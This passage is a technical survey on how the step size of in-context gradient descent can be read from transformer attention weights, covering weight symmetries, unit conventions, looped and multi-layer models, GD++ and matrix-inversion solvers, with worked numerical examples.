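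Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, prove that in softmax attention these are the only continuous symmetries near weights whose matrices have full rank and whose heads all have different score paths. Their result also covers grouped-query attention, where heads that share one key and one value matrix also share one change of basis. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, adds a discrete symmetry, the reordering of heads, so a head's index carries no information either.

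These symmetries also make it unreliable to search for the step size by looking for the weights with the largest gradients. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied each head's query matrix by a constant $c$ and its key matrix by $1/c$, with a different constant for each head, and rescaled the value and output matrices in the same way. This changed the gradients but not the predictions. In 66 tests on single layers of text classifiers, the three heads with the largest gradients before the change and the three after it had a median of one head in common. Ranking heads by the effect of removing them gave the same top three in all 66 tests. In the most extreme case of pruning by gradient size, two equivalent versions of one classifier each lost 22 heads, 18 of them the same, and one version then had an accuracy of 50.92% and the other 94.84%. A large gradient on a weight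 is therefore no evidence that the weight sets the step size, whereas the change in output after an intervention on a whole head is at least a property of the function.

### Units of the inputs, the loss and the targets

Multiplying the weights out doesn't yet give a unique number, because the step size also depends on how we describe the regression problem.

| Change in the description | Step size that compensates | What breaks the tie |
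|---|---|---|
| Inputs multiplied by $c$ | $\eta/c^2$ | Stating the units of the inputs |
| Summed instead of averaged loss | $\eta/N$ | Stating the loss; varying $N$ shows which value stays constant |
| Loss without the factor ½ | $\eta/2$ | Stating the loss |
| Targets multiplied by $b$, one step from zero | $\eta/b$ | A second step, or a non-zero start |
| $m$ times as many small steps | $\eta/m$ | A steep direction, or the predictions between steps |

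The effective step size depends on the square of the input scale because both the example and the query contain that scale. The scale is easy to overlook in a transformer because an embedding matrix may multiply the inputs before attention. If the matrix doubles them, a step size of 0.5 in the layer's internal units is a step size of 2 in the units of the prompt.

The loss convention causes errors even among people who know it well. Ahn and colleagues use a loss with the factor $1/2n$ and give its curvature the same factor, but differentiating twice gives $1/n$. The error doesn't affect their argument, which needs the curvature only up to a constant, but a step size computed from their printed formula would be off by a factor of two.

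The scale of the target outputs is ambiguous only when a layer takes a single step from zero. The prediction is then proportional to the outputs, so a layer with step size 0.5 makes the same prediction as one that internally doubles the outputs and uses step size 0.25. On the small prompt, both reach $w=2.5$. After a second step, the layer with the original outputs is at $w=1.875$ and the one with doubled outputs is at $w=3.44$, because this step compares the outputs with the current predictions, and the doubled outputs are best fit by $w=4$. If the model doubles the outputs before the updates and halves the prediction afterward, the result is the same as with no rescaling, since gradient descent on squared error doesn't depend on the units of the targets.

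A larger step size can only approximately replace a larger number of steps. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, $k$ steps leave a fraction $(1-\eta\lambda)^k$ of the error, which is close to $e^{-k\eta\lambda}$ when $\eta\lambda$ is small. On the small prompt, where $\lambda=2.5$, five steps of 0.02 leave 77.4% of the error and ten steps of 0.01 leave 77.6%. In most experiments, this difference would be too small to detect from the final prediction. Multiplying the inputs by 6.3 raises the curvature to about 100. Five steps of 0.02 would then leave nearly all of the error with its sign reversed, while ten steps of 0.01 would leave almost none.

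### Softmax and normalisation

With softmax, scaling up the score path can no longer be offset by scaling down the value path. If the scores of the two layers in the first table are passed through a softmax, the layer with gains 1 and 0.5 outputs 3.64, while the layer with gains 2 and 0.25 outputs 6.72 because its larger scores concentrate more attention on the second example. Henry and colleagues prove that, for one layer, the output on all sequences determines both paths unless the value path is zero. For deeper softmax networks, they offer a conjecture and a numerical check on two layers. In practice the difference may be hard to measure, since softmax is close to linear when the scores are small.

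The change of basis between keys and queries still leaves attention unchanged under softmax, which receives only their dot products. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) notes that softmax adds another invariance, because adding the same constant to all of a query's scores has no effect. A bias vector on the keys adds such a constant. In linear attention, the same bias would add a multiple of the summed values to the output, which isn't part of a gradient step.

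Position encodings can remove some of the freedom to change basis. Rotary embeddings, which many language models use, rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, and a change of basis must be compatible with these rotations. According to *GaugeQuant* (2026), this limits the allowed rotations in a head of width $d_k$ to $d_k/2$ separate plane rotations. Kim notes that plain rescaling remains possible. These restrictions do not apply to the value and output matrices.

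*Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) says only that normalisation layers generally reduce the symmetry, but they can also prevent an exact gradient step. If a layer divides each token in the small prompt by its length before attention, then $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ become the same vector, and the query $(3,0)$ becomes $(1,0)$, as would $(30,0)$. The attention output is then identical for both queries, so this layer cannot take an exact gradient step with any weights. A model can avoid this by storing the size of the input in another coordinate, but its step size then depends on how it stores it.

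With linear attention, value and score gains can still offset each other when whole tokens are normalised, because the normalisation comes before the four matrices. Any learned gains in the normalisation layer should be multiplied into the paths. Some models also normalise the queries and keys. The overall scale of $W_K$ or $W_Q$ then has no effect, and a separate temperature sets the size of the scores.

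### The split that training produces

Although the predictions don't determine the split between $v$ and $s$, training does end at some particular split. Under gradient flow, the loss depends on the two gains only through $\eta = vs$, so

$$\dot v = -s\,L'(\eta),\qquad \dot s = -v\,L'(\eta),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(v^2-s^2\right)=0 .$$

The difference between the squares of the two gains never changes. If both gains start near zero, they stay nearly equal, and a layer that learns a step size of 0.5 ends with a gain of about 0.71 in each path. If the same layer starts with $v=2$ and $s=0$, it ends with $v=2.02$ and $s=0.248$. The final split depends on the initial weights and gives no further information about the algorithm.

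This explains the two numbers that Zhang and colleagues' theorem gives. The score and value paths in their model start balanced, meaning that their norms are equal, and gradient flow keeps them balanced. The ten diagonal entries of 0.388 give the score path a norm of $\sqrt{10}\times 0.388 = 1.227$, the same as the single entry in the value path. A balanced one-dimensional model with the same step size would have an entry of 0.69 in each path. Anyone who compared only the value entries would wrongly conclude that Zhang and colleagues' model takes steps 1.8 times larger than the one-dimensional model.

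The balanced split also depends on how many matrices the layer has. If key and query are separate, the step size is a product of three factors, and each ends at $0.5^{1/3}\approx 0.79$, which gives a score gain of 0.63 instead of 0.71. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) derives this cubic form for linear attention under gradient flow, with one cubic term for each input direction. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), a trained embedding matrix feeds both keys and queries, so it appears twice in the product, and the combined gain grows as the fifth power of a common scale.

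Balance in these results is partly an assumption that makes the equations solvable, because the starting points are chosen. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) sets the initial scale of the value matrix so that a conservation law used in the analysis holds. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) deliberately starts with larger weights in the score path, because a conserved quantity then keeps them above zero throughout training.

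For full matrices, Nguyen and Montúfar show that gradient flow in a standard softmax head conserves $W_QW_Q^\top - W_KW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_V^\top - W_O^\top W_O$. Any other conserved quantity is locally a function of these. None of them connects the value path to the score path, as we should expect, because softmax prevents rescaling one to compensate for the other. They also don't fix the basis, since rotating the keys and queries together keeps balanced matrices balanced. Individual coordinates therefore remain arbitrary even after perfectly balanced training.

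The derivation above assumes gradient flow, so it doesn't hold for Adam, the optimiser von Oswald and colleagues used, which rescales the gradient of each weight separately. If every weight moved at the same speed, the conserved quantity would be $v-s$, and the layer that starts at 2 and 0 would end at 2.22 and 0.22. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly throughout training, pulls the two gains towards each other. Nguyen and Montúfar trained a language model with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and found that the quantities gradient flow conserves can stay roughly constant while the loss falls, though for some blocks of weights they drifted during long training. In eight public models, Kim had to multiply one matrix of a pair by between 0.837 and 1.077 to balance it with its partner. That corresponds to norm ratios between about 0.70 and 1.16, so these pairs are close to balanced,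 but not close enough to assume that they are.

### Multiplying the factors out

For a linear attention layer, the following procedure gives a number that the choice of representative doesn't affect.

1. Multiply any embedding, normalisation gains and readout into the neighbouring matrices, including their signs.
2. For each head, compute $W_OW_V$ and $W_Q^\top W_K$. Keep only the blocks that reach the prediction, multiply the value gain by the score block, and add up the heads.
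3. Express the inputs in the units of the prompt and the loss as $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i r_i^2$. If the layer sums over the examples without averaging, multiply by $N$.
4. Report the resulting matrix $A$. If it is a multiple of the identity, that multiple is the step size.
5. Compute the curvature matrix $H$ for a stated set of prompts and report the contraction factors, which are the eigenvalues of $I-AH$.

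Suppose a one-dimensional layer has a key weight of 5, a query weight of $-0.02$, a value weight of 0.5 and an output weight of 5. The key and query weights multiply to a score gain of $-0.1$, and the value and output weights multiply to a value gain of 2.5. The product of the two gains is $-0.25$, which becomes 0.25 when the model reverses the sign at the readout. Because the layer uses a plain sum, the step size on the small prompt, where $N=2$, is $2\times 0.25=0.5$. The contraction factor is then $1-0.5\times 2.5=-0.25$, so the prediction error goes from 6 to $-1.5$, which matches the prediction of 7.5.

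The contraction factors are safer to report. They don't depend on whether the loss is a sum or an average, because switching between the two rescales the curvature and the step size by factors that cancel. They also don't depend on the units or basis of the inputs. If we replace every $x$ by $Mx$, with $M$ invertible, the product $AH$ becomes $M^{-\top}(AH)M^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues.

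Individual step sizes are much less stable. The preconditioner for ten examples with input variances 2.5 and 0.1 had step sizes of 0.332 and 2.70. If we first rescale both inputs to variance 1, the same layer has step sizes of 0.83 and 0.27, so the shallow direction now gets the smaller step instead of the larger one. The average contraction factors remain 0.17 and 0.73.

### Claims about a single matrix

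The learning rate of a linear attention layer can be moved from the output matrix to the key matrix, or spread over all four weight matrices, without changing what the layer computes. It is therefore not meaningful to say that the computation keeps its learning rate in the output matrix. Intervening on the weights can't locate it either, because doubling any one of $W_O$, $W_V$, $W_K$ or $W_Q$ doubles the step. For the same reason, we can't claim that one coordinate of the key vector stores the learning rate, or infer that the step size is growing because the value gain grows during training.

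Claims about the product of the weights remain meaningful despite the rescaling ambiguity. We can say that a layer's step size is 0.5 in stated units, that it rose from 0.2 during training, or that the layer overshoots in one direction. We can also attribute a *change* to one matrix. If fine-tuning altered only $W_V$ and the step size halved, the change in $W_V$ is responsible. In a softmax layer, we can also make separate claims about the score path and the value path, because the output determines both. Claims about the key matrix or the query matrix alone are still not meaningful, because their basis is arbitrary.

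## Reading a step size for each layer of a deep or looped model

A model with several layers can take several steps, so we need a step size for each one. The single-layer procedure still gives us each step size, but whether that size is too large or too small depends on the other layers.

### One update per layer

In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer takes its gradient step on the residuals that the previous layer left in the context tokens.

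For the small prompt with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ and the query $x=3$, a first layer with a step size of 0.1 raises the prediction from 0 to 1.5 and changes the context tokens to $(1, 1.5)$ and $(2, 3)$. A second layer with a step size of 0.3 computes the sum $1.5\cdot(1\cdot 3)+3\cdot(2\cdot 3)=22.5$ and multiplies it by $0.3/2$, which adds 3.375 and brings the prediction to 4.875. The error falls from 6 to 4.5 to 1.125, so the contraction factors are 0.75 and 0.25, which match $1-0.1\times 2.5$ and $1-0.3\times 2.5$.

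With $K$ layers, the fraction of the error left in a direction with curvature $\lambda$ is the product of the layers' contraction factors:

$$(1-\eta_1\lambda)(1-\eta_2\lambda)\cdots(1-\eta_K\lambda).$$

*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) derives the matrix version, in which every layer has its own preconditioner. A looped transformer uses the same weights in every pass, so all its steps have the same size and the product becomes $(1-\eta\lambda)^K$.

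Some layers may not take a gradient step. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and outputs in separate tokens, a trained two-layer model matched one step of gradient descent. Shortly before the loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token. They interpret this as the first layer copying each example's output into the token that holds its input, so only the second layer takes a gradient step.

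### Unequal steps

Separate step sizes are useful even though every layer works on the same regression problem. If a prompt has curvatures between 1 and 3, the best constant step size is $2/(1+3)=0.5$, and two such steps leave at most 25% of the error in any direction.

If the two steps can differ, the best choice comes from the Chebyshev polynomial $2u^2-1$. It stays between $-1$ and 1 when $u$ does, and outside that range it grows faster than any other quadratic with this property. Setting $u=2-\lambda$ maps the curvatures from 1 to 3 onto this range. At $\lambda=0$ the polynomial equals 7, and dividing by 7 gives a product of two contraction factors:

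$$\frac{2(2-\lambda)^2-1}{7} = 1-\tfrac87\lambda+\tfrac27\lambda^2 \approx (1-0.369\lambda)(1-0.774\lambda).$$

Steps of 0.369 and 0.774 therefore leave at most one seventh of the error, or 14.3%.

| Curvature | Factor for step 0.369 | Factor for step 0.774 | Product | Two steps of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.26 | −0.55 | −0.143 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.11 | −1.32 | 0.143 | 0.25 |

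At curvature 3, the larger step makes the error 32% bigger and reverses its sign. Repeating a step of that size would diverge, since the limit on a constant step size is $2/3\approx 0.667$. The two steps together still shrink the error because the smaller one removes 89% of it in that direction. So a single layer with a step size above the limit isn't evidence against gradient descent.

The advantage of unequal steps grows with depth. For the same curvatures, five equal steps leave at most 3.1% of the error and the best five unequal steps leave 0.28%.

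Training minimises the average error over prompts and not the worst case, so a trained model should learn a somewhat different schedule. We can calculate it for standard Gaussian inputs with ten dimensions, ten examples and no noise. The share of the squared error left after two steps $a$ and $b$ is the average of $(1-a\lambda)^2(1-b\lambda)^2$, which depends only on the averages of $\lambda$, $\lambda^2$, $\lambda^3$ and $\lambda^4$. These are 1, 2.1, 5.64 and 17.34, and minimising over $a$ and $b$ gives:

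| Model | Best step sizes | Squared error left |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.476 | 52.4% |
| One layer, looped twice | 0.457 and 0.457 | 40.7% |
| Two separate layers | 0.298 and 0.895 | 36.7% |

The looped model's step size is close to the single layer's, but neither layer of the untied model has a step size close to that value. Someone who applied the one-layer formula $n/(n+d+1)$ to each untied layer would expect a step size of 0.476 in both and wrongly conclude that both were badly trained.

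### What the final output reveals

The final prediction doesn't depend on the order of the steps, because the contraction factors are numbers and we can multiply them in any order. On the small prompt, steps of 0.1 and 0.3 give 4.875 in either order.

We can still recover the set of step sizes from the final output if we measure the remaining error at enough different curvatures. After two steps, the fraction of the error left at curvature $\lambda$ is $1-s\lambda+p\lambda^2$, where $s$ is the sum of the step sizes and $p$ is their product. Many pairs of step sizes leave the same fraction at a single curvature, so we need to measure at least two. For example, if a model leaves one seventh of the error at both $\lambda=1$ and $\lambda=3$, then $s=8/7$ and $p=2/7$, so the step sizes are 0.369 and 0.774. If $s^2$ is smaller than $4p$, no two real step sizes fit, and the model isn't taking two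 plain gradient steps.

To find the order, we have to read the prediction between layers. Applying the model's final readout to the query token after the first layer gives 1.5 if the step of 0.1 came first and 4.5 if the step of 0.3 did. Dividing the error after each layer by the error before it gives that layer's contraction factor, from which we can calculate its step size.

This reading assumes that every layer stores its prediction in the same place and format. Looping favours a shared format because the same weights read and write the prediction on every pass. In an untied model, the training loss depends only on the final output, so an intermediate layer could store the prediction in another form. We should therefore check that the step sizes from the intermediate readouts have the same sum and product as those from the final output.

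The order does affect the final output when the layers have different preconditioners, since matrices generally don't commute. It also matters when a layer changes the inputs for later layers, as happens in trained multi-layer models.

### GD++ in trained models

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer that they looped twice. The model did better than two steps of gradient descent with a tuned step size, so the two passes can't both have been plain gradient steps. Early in training, its predictions agreed well with those of gradient descent, but the agreement declined as the model began to outperform it.

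They could explain the trained model with GD++, a variant of gradient descent in which each layer also transforms the inputs. Every input $x$, including the query's, becomes $(I-gH)x$, where $H$ is the curvature matrix of the prompt and $g$ is a number stored in the weights. They write the parameter as $\gamma$ and use a sum over examples in place of $H$, so their value is $g/N$. The transformation needs no extra head, since the value path can write to both the input slot and the output slot.

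A direction with curvature $\lambda$ has curvature $\lambda(1-g\lambda)^2$ in the next layer. The transformation therefore reduces large curvatures much more than small ones, which makes it easier for one step size to suit all directions. For a model looped twice, the fraction of the error left is

$$(1-\eta\lambda)\left(1-\eta\lambda(1-g\lambda)^2\right).$$

With $\eta=0.8$ and $g=0.12$, the two passes leave at most 7.6% of the error for curvatures between 1 and 3, about half of what the best pair of unequal plain steps leaves. In the steepest direction, the first pass multiplies the error by $-1.4$ and the second by 0.017. Plain gradient descent with a constant step of 0.8 would diverge there, so the step size alone would misrepresent what this model does.

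The trained looped model matched GD++ with a tuned $\eta$ and $g$ almost perfectly, both on prompts like those in training and on others. Von Oswald and colleagues also averaged its weights with those of the GD++ construction, after correcting for scale, and the resulting model behaved the same way. In a model looped three times, both parameters were visible on the diagonal of the value path. The entries for the input coordinates were equal in size and correct for curvature, while the last entry acts as the learning rate. Rescaling the value path relative to the score path changes both kinds of entry by the same factor, so their ratio $g/\eta$ is a property of the computation.

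When a layer sums over examples, the curvature parameter, like the step size, has to be multiplied by the number of examples before it can be compared across prompt lengths. In models looped twice, the values in the weights were 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029 for prompts of 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples. Multiplied by the number of examples, they are 1.79, 2.48, 2.80 and 2.90, so the correction gets stronger relative to the average curvature as prompts get longer, even though the raw values fall.

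For 25 examples, von Oswald and colleagues report eigenvalues of the summed matrix between 0.097 and 7.712 across 10,000 tasks, a ratio of about 80. The transformation with 0.099 narrows this range to about 0.095 to 1.50, a ratio of about 16.

A five-layer model with separate weights needed its own $\eta$ and $g$ for every layer, ten parameters in all. With these, GD++ again agreed almost perfectly with the transformer, whose loss was close to zero. The researchers chose the GD++ parameters by minimising the regression loss, not the difference from the transformer, so the agreement isn't just due to flexible curve fitting. In their construction, only nine of the ten parameters can affect the prediction. The last layer's $g$ changes the inputs after their last use, so it can't be inferred from the model's outputs.

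The evidence is weaker for the step sizes of individual layers. Averaging the five-layer model's weights with those of the construction raised the loss for most random starts. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to scalings in one layer that affect other layers, which their correction doesn't remove. GD++ allows such scaling. If $g=0.2$ in the first layer, the inputs of the small prompt shrink by half, and the second layer then needs four times the gain for the same effect. A gain of 0.8 in that layer would therefore be a step size of only 0.2 in the prompt's original units. So agreement between the whole model and GD++ doesn't confirm the five layers' step sizes.

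Deep untied models also matched gradient descent less closely on inputs far outside the training range. For models with more than two layers, the researchers clipped all token values to between $-10$ and 10 in both the transformer and gradient descent. Clipping limits how far either loss can rise, which partly explains why the losses are similar on very large inputs.

A model looped ten times performed worse than the five-layer model with separate weights, and von Oswald and colleagues attribute the difference to the separate weights. Even for plain gradient descent, five well-chosen steps can beat ten equal ones if the curvatures vary enough. For curvatures between 1 and 100, ten equal steps leave up to 82% of the error, while the best five unequal steps leave up to 65%. Ten equal steps are better when the curvatures are between 1 and 3. The prompts in these experiments had ten examples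 in ten dimensions, so their smallest curvature was often close to zero and their curvatures varied widely.

### What training finds in a looped model

Gatmiry and colleagues studied one linear attention layer looped $L$ times on noiseless prompts whose inputs have covariance $\Sigma$ and whose task weights have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. They fixed all the weights except the preconditioner $A$ in the score path and a vector in the value path that mixes inputs into the outputs. They proved that, for long enough prompts, every global minimiser sets the vector to zero, so the model takes exactly $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with $A$ close to $\Sigma^{-1}$.

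They also proved that gradient flow on $A$ gets close to the minimum when $\Sigma=I$, although the loss isn't convex. The key step is to show that the gradient can't be small while the loss is still large, so training can't stall at a poor solution.

For two loops and ten dimensions, a prompt is "long enough" for the theorem only if it has about 650 million examples, and even then the theorem allows values of $A$ up to five times $\Sigma^{-1}$. The bound would need about $4\times10^{21}$ examples to fix $A$ to within 10%. In the paper's experiments, training worked with far shorter prompts, and $A$ reportedly came very close to the identity even when prompts had fewer examples than dimensions. With so few examples, $A$ can only be close to a multiple of the identity, not the identity itself. The best shared step size for ten examples in ten dimensions is 0.457, so $A$ should approach 0.457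 times the identity in that case.

Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) also object, in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, that the final loss guaranteed by Gatmiry and colleagues' theorem is higher than the loss a single layer achieves with one step, for any number of examples, dimensions and loops. The theorem therefore doesn't show that looping helps.

Huang and colleagues close this gap for inputs with equal variances by estimating more tightly how much the curvature varies between prompts. If the number of examples exceeds the dimension $d$ by logarithmic factors and the number of loops is of order $\log d$, gradient flow on $A$ reaches a loss that is polynomially small in $d$. The number of loops is logarithmic because each loop shrinks the error by a roughly constant factor, and the total initial error is proportional to $d$.

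Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency*, obtain a simpler bound by choosing the model's weights by hand. In their task, the model must output a vector whose product with the unknown task weights equals a given number, which they regard as equivalent to regression. After $T$ loops the relative error is at most $\exp(-T/2\kappa)$, where the condition number $\kappa$ is the prompt's largest curvature divided by its smallest. For Gaussian inputs, $\kappa$ stays bounded if the number of examples grows in proportion to the dimension. In four dimensions, $\kappa$ averaged 4.57 for prompts of 16 examples and 1.62 for prompts of 128. At these averages, the bound guarantees a relative error below 1% after 43 and 15 loops, respectively.

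This result doesn't show where a trained model would hold its step size. Chen and colleagues multiply each layer's output by a step size set to one divided by the prompt's largest curvature. Whoever runs the model must calculate this number for every prompt, whereas the looped model of Gatmiry and colleagues has to learn one preconditioner for all prompts. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues also run gradient descent directly, without a trained transformer.

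### When extra depth helps

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* calculates how much depth helps looped linear attention when the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow together with a fixed ratio $\alpha=n/d$. When all inputs and tasks have equal variances, training from zero keeps the preconditioner a multiple of the identity. The final loss then equals that of $L$ gradient steps with the best constant step size.

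Without noise, the formula derived earlier for the share of squared error left after one step becomes $1/(1+\alpha)$. (The paper prints the square of this, which contradicts its general formula.) Unlimited depth leaves $1-\alpha$ when there are fewer examples than dimensions and nothing otherwise. The difference is greatest when there are as many examples as dimensions, where one step leaves half the error and unlimited depth removes all of it. The difference shrinks as the context grows beyond that point, and one step is enough for very long contexts.

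The model in this theory divides every layer's output by the number of layers. A learned multiple of 5 in a ten-layer model therefore corresponds to a step size of 0.5, and comparing learned multiples across models of different depths would be misleading.

If the covariance differs across directions but is the same for every prompt, depth again helps only when the context is limited. With very long prompts, one step using a stored $\Sigma^{-1}$ is enough. If each prompt has a randomly rotated covariance, no stored preconditioner fits them all, and depth improves the result even with unlimited context. For example, if curvatures range from 1 to 3 in unknown directions, one step of size 0.5 leaves up to half the error however many examples the prompt contains, and each further loop halves this bound.

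### Looping beyond the training depth

Running a looped model for more passes than it had in training shows whether it has learned a step that works repeatedly. For plain gradient descent, a step works repeatedly only if the prompt's largest curvature stays below $2/\eta$.

When von Oswald and colleagues repeatedly applied a layer trained for a single step, the loss diverged quickly, as did that of gradient descent with the best step size for one step. Multiplying each update by 0.75 made both losses fall steadily for 50 steps. The losses diverged because the step size derived earlier for their uniform inputs, 1.52, is too large for any prompt whose largest curvature exceeds 1.32. The average curvature is 1/3, but with ten examples in ten dimensions the largest is typically around 1, and in some prompts it exceeds 1.32. Multiplying the updates by 0.75 raises this threshold to 1.75.

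Gatmiry and colleagues found that models trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops, including on inputs with a different covariance. Training with more loops favors a smaller step because overshooting can increase the error on every pass. In a direction with a contraction factor of $-1.2$, the squared error is 1.44 times its original value after one pass and 6.2 times after five.

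Even so, the average error can't keep falling indefinitely. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so for any fixed step size, a few prompts have a curvature above the threshold. Their errors grow exponentially with the number of loops and eventually dominate the average. A finite test set may not include any of these prompts.

Extra loops can also increase the error when the input distribution changes. Gatmiry and colleagues' guarantee for new data requires the test covariance to be less than twice the training covariance in every direction. Beyond that limit, the formula in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* implies that the error grows with each pass. If a direction has 2.5 times its training variance, each pass of a model that has stored $\Sigma^{-1}$ multiplies the error there by $-1.5$, so its magnitude is 2.25 times as large after two passes and 7.6 times as large after five.

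In a model with separate layers, the result depends on which layers we repeat. Repeating both layers, with steps 0.369 and 0.774, reduces the error to a seventh or less each time, but repeating only the second layer diverges at curvature 3. In GD++, each pass also shrinks the inputs, so later passes take smaller effective steps even though the weights never change. In the example with $\eta=0.8$ and $g=0.12$, a curvature of 3 falls to 1.23, 0.89 and 0.71 over the first three passes.

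### Generated tokens in place of layers

A model can also take several steps by generating its intermediate results as tokens, as language models do in a chain of thought. Huang and colleagues study this with a single linear attention layer that must output the task weights $w$. The prompt contains the examples and a token with the starting guess $w_0=0$. The model generates a token containing $w_1$, then generates $w_2$ from the extended sequence, and so on, with each new token replacing one layer of a deep model.

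These tokens make the step size easy to measure because we don't have to guess how a hidden layer stores its prediction. On the small prompt, a step size of 0.1 produces the weights 0.5, 0.875 and 1.156, and each step leaves 75% of the previous distance to 2.

The training data determine the step size here. Huang and colleagues generated the training sequences by running gradient descent with a chosen $\eta$, and trained the model to predict each next weight vector, with the true weights as the last target. Their experiment used $\eta=0.4$, ten dimensions and 20 examples. Starting from random weights, the model learned the pattern of a gradient step, with $-0.4/a$ in its value path and $a$ in its score path for some number $a$. The sign of $a$ depended on the random start, but the product is $-0.4$ whatever $a$ is, which gives a step size of 0.4.

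Without intermediate tokens, the best step size for a single step on these prompts would be $20/31\approx0.645$. The model instead learned the step size used in its training sequences, which works better over many steps. With 10 to 40 generated steps, its error was close to zero, far below the lowest error a single step can achieve.

Their convergence theorem covers step sizes between 0.1 and 0.9 and on the order of $\log d$ training steps. It assumes an initialization in which only the relevant blocks are non-zero, and it fixes one entry of the score path at $-1$ to remove the freedom to rescale.

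Low training loss alone doesn't guarantee good results at inference. During training the model is given the correct previous weights, but at inference it continues from its own output, so small errors could build up. Huang and colleagues prove that the accumulated error stays small even if the model takes more steps than in training, as long as the number of steps remains of order $\log d$. This also holds for inputs with a different covariance than in training, provided that its eigenvalues aren't close to 0 or to $2/\eta$, which is 5 for the model in the experiment.

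## Checking whether the model uses a learning rate at all

Reading a step size from each layer assumes that the model takes gradient steps. But a model can also solve a regression problem by inverting a matrix built from the inputs. That method has no step size, though fitting a step size to the model will still produce a number. Before we report that number as a learning rate, we have to rule out solvers that don't use one.

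### Solvers without a step size

Write $S=\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, which is $N$ times the curvature matrix $H$. Least squares has a closed-form solution, and ridge regression adds a penalty of strength $\rho$ on large weights:

$$w_{\text{LS}} = S^{-1}\sum_i y_ix_i,\qquad w_{\text{ridge}} = (S+\rho I)^{-1}\sum_i y_ix_i.$$

On the small prompt with examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, $S=\sum x_i^2=5$ and $\sum x_i y_i=10$. Least squares gives $w=2$ and predicts 6 for $x=3$, while ridge regression with $\rho=1$ gives $w=10/6$ and predicts 5. The only parameter left is the ridge strength $\rho$, and its best value for Gaussian data is the noise variance divided by the variance of the task weights.

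A model can also build up the inverse one example at a time. Let $P_i$ be the inverse of $S+\rho I$ after $i$ examples, with $P_0=I/\rho$. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives

$$P_i = P_{i-1}-\frac{P_{i-1}x_ix_i^\top P_{i-1}}{1+x_i^\top P_{i-1}x_i},\qquad w_i = w_{i-1}+P_ix_i\,(y_i-w_{i-1}^\top x_i).$$

The update of $w$ looks like a gradient step on one example, with the matrix $P_i$ in place of the step size. But the inputs and $\rho$ fully determine $P_i$. With $\rho=1$, $P_i$ falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/6 on the small prompt, and $w$ goes from 0 to 1 to 10/6, the ridge solution.

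Newton's iteration for matrix inversion improves an estimate $M_k$ of $S^{-1}$ using all examples at once:

$$M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k,\qquad w_k=M_k\sum_i y_ix_i.$$

Each iteration squares the remaining error, since $I-M_{k+1}S=(I-M_kS)^2$. This is called quadratic convergence. The free parameter is the scale of the starting matrix. If $M_0=(\eta/N)I$, the error after $k$ iterations is $(I-\eta H)^{2^k}$, exactly the error left by $2^k$ gradient steps of size $\eta$. The initial scale therefore sets the step size of an equivalent gradient descent, although the model never runs those steps one by one. With $\eta=0.1$, the predictions on the small prompt are 1.5, 2.63, 4.10, 5.40 and 5.94, the same as after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 gradient steps.

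Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, start from $M_0=\alpha S$, which converges if $\alpha$ lies strictly between 0 and $2/\lambda_{\max}(S)^2$. Doubling every input divides this upper limit by 16, but divides the limit on a gradient step by only 4. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, give the upper limit itself as $\alpha$. At that value, the error factor in the steepest direction starts at $-1$, becomes 1 after one iteration and stays there, so the iteration never converges in that direction. Any slightly smaller value avoids the problem.

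### What a match with least squares proves

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) constructs transformers for both kinds of algorithm. With $d$ input dimensions, a fixed number of layers can take one gradient step on one example using hidden vectors of size proportional to $d$. A Sherman–Morrison update also needs a fixed number of layers, but the size of its hidden vectors grows with $d^2$ because they hold a matrix. Each further step needs another group of layers.

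They then trained transformers on prompts with eight-dimensional inputs and 40 examples. The normalised squared difference between a 16-layer model's predictions and those of least squares was below 0.01 for almost any number of examples. This held even with fewer than eight examples, where many weight vectors fit and the model's predictions matched those of the smallest one. Nearest-neighbour methods, one step of gradient descent and one pass of stochastic gradient descent all matched the model's predictions less well.

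This result doesn't rule out gradient descent, because the comparison left out gradient descent with many steps. The experiment follows Garg and colleagues' noiseless task, where least squares is the best possible predictor, and any algorithm that runs for long enough converges to the least-squares solution.

With added noise, the model best matched ridge regression, with the optimal ridge strength at every noise level tested. But the best gradient step also gets smaller as noise increases, so a response to noise isn't enough to show that the model uses ridge regression.

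The best match also depended on depth. On prompts without noise, one-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though still a poor fit. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. A ridge penalty has no statistical use without noise, so the two- to four-layer models may not have finished converging. Like ridge regression, a few gradient steps leave most of their error in low-curvature directions. For example, four steps of size 0.2 leave 41% of the error at curvature 1 and 2.6% at curvature 3.

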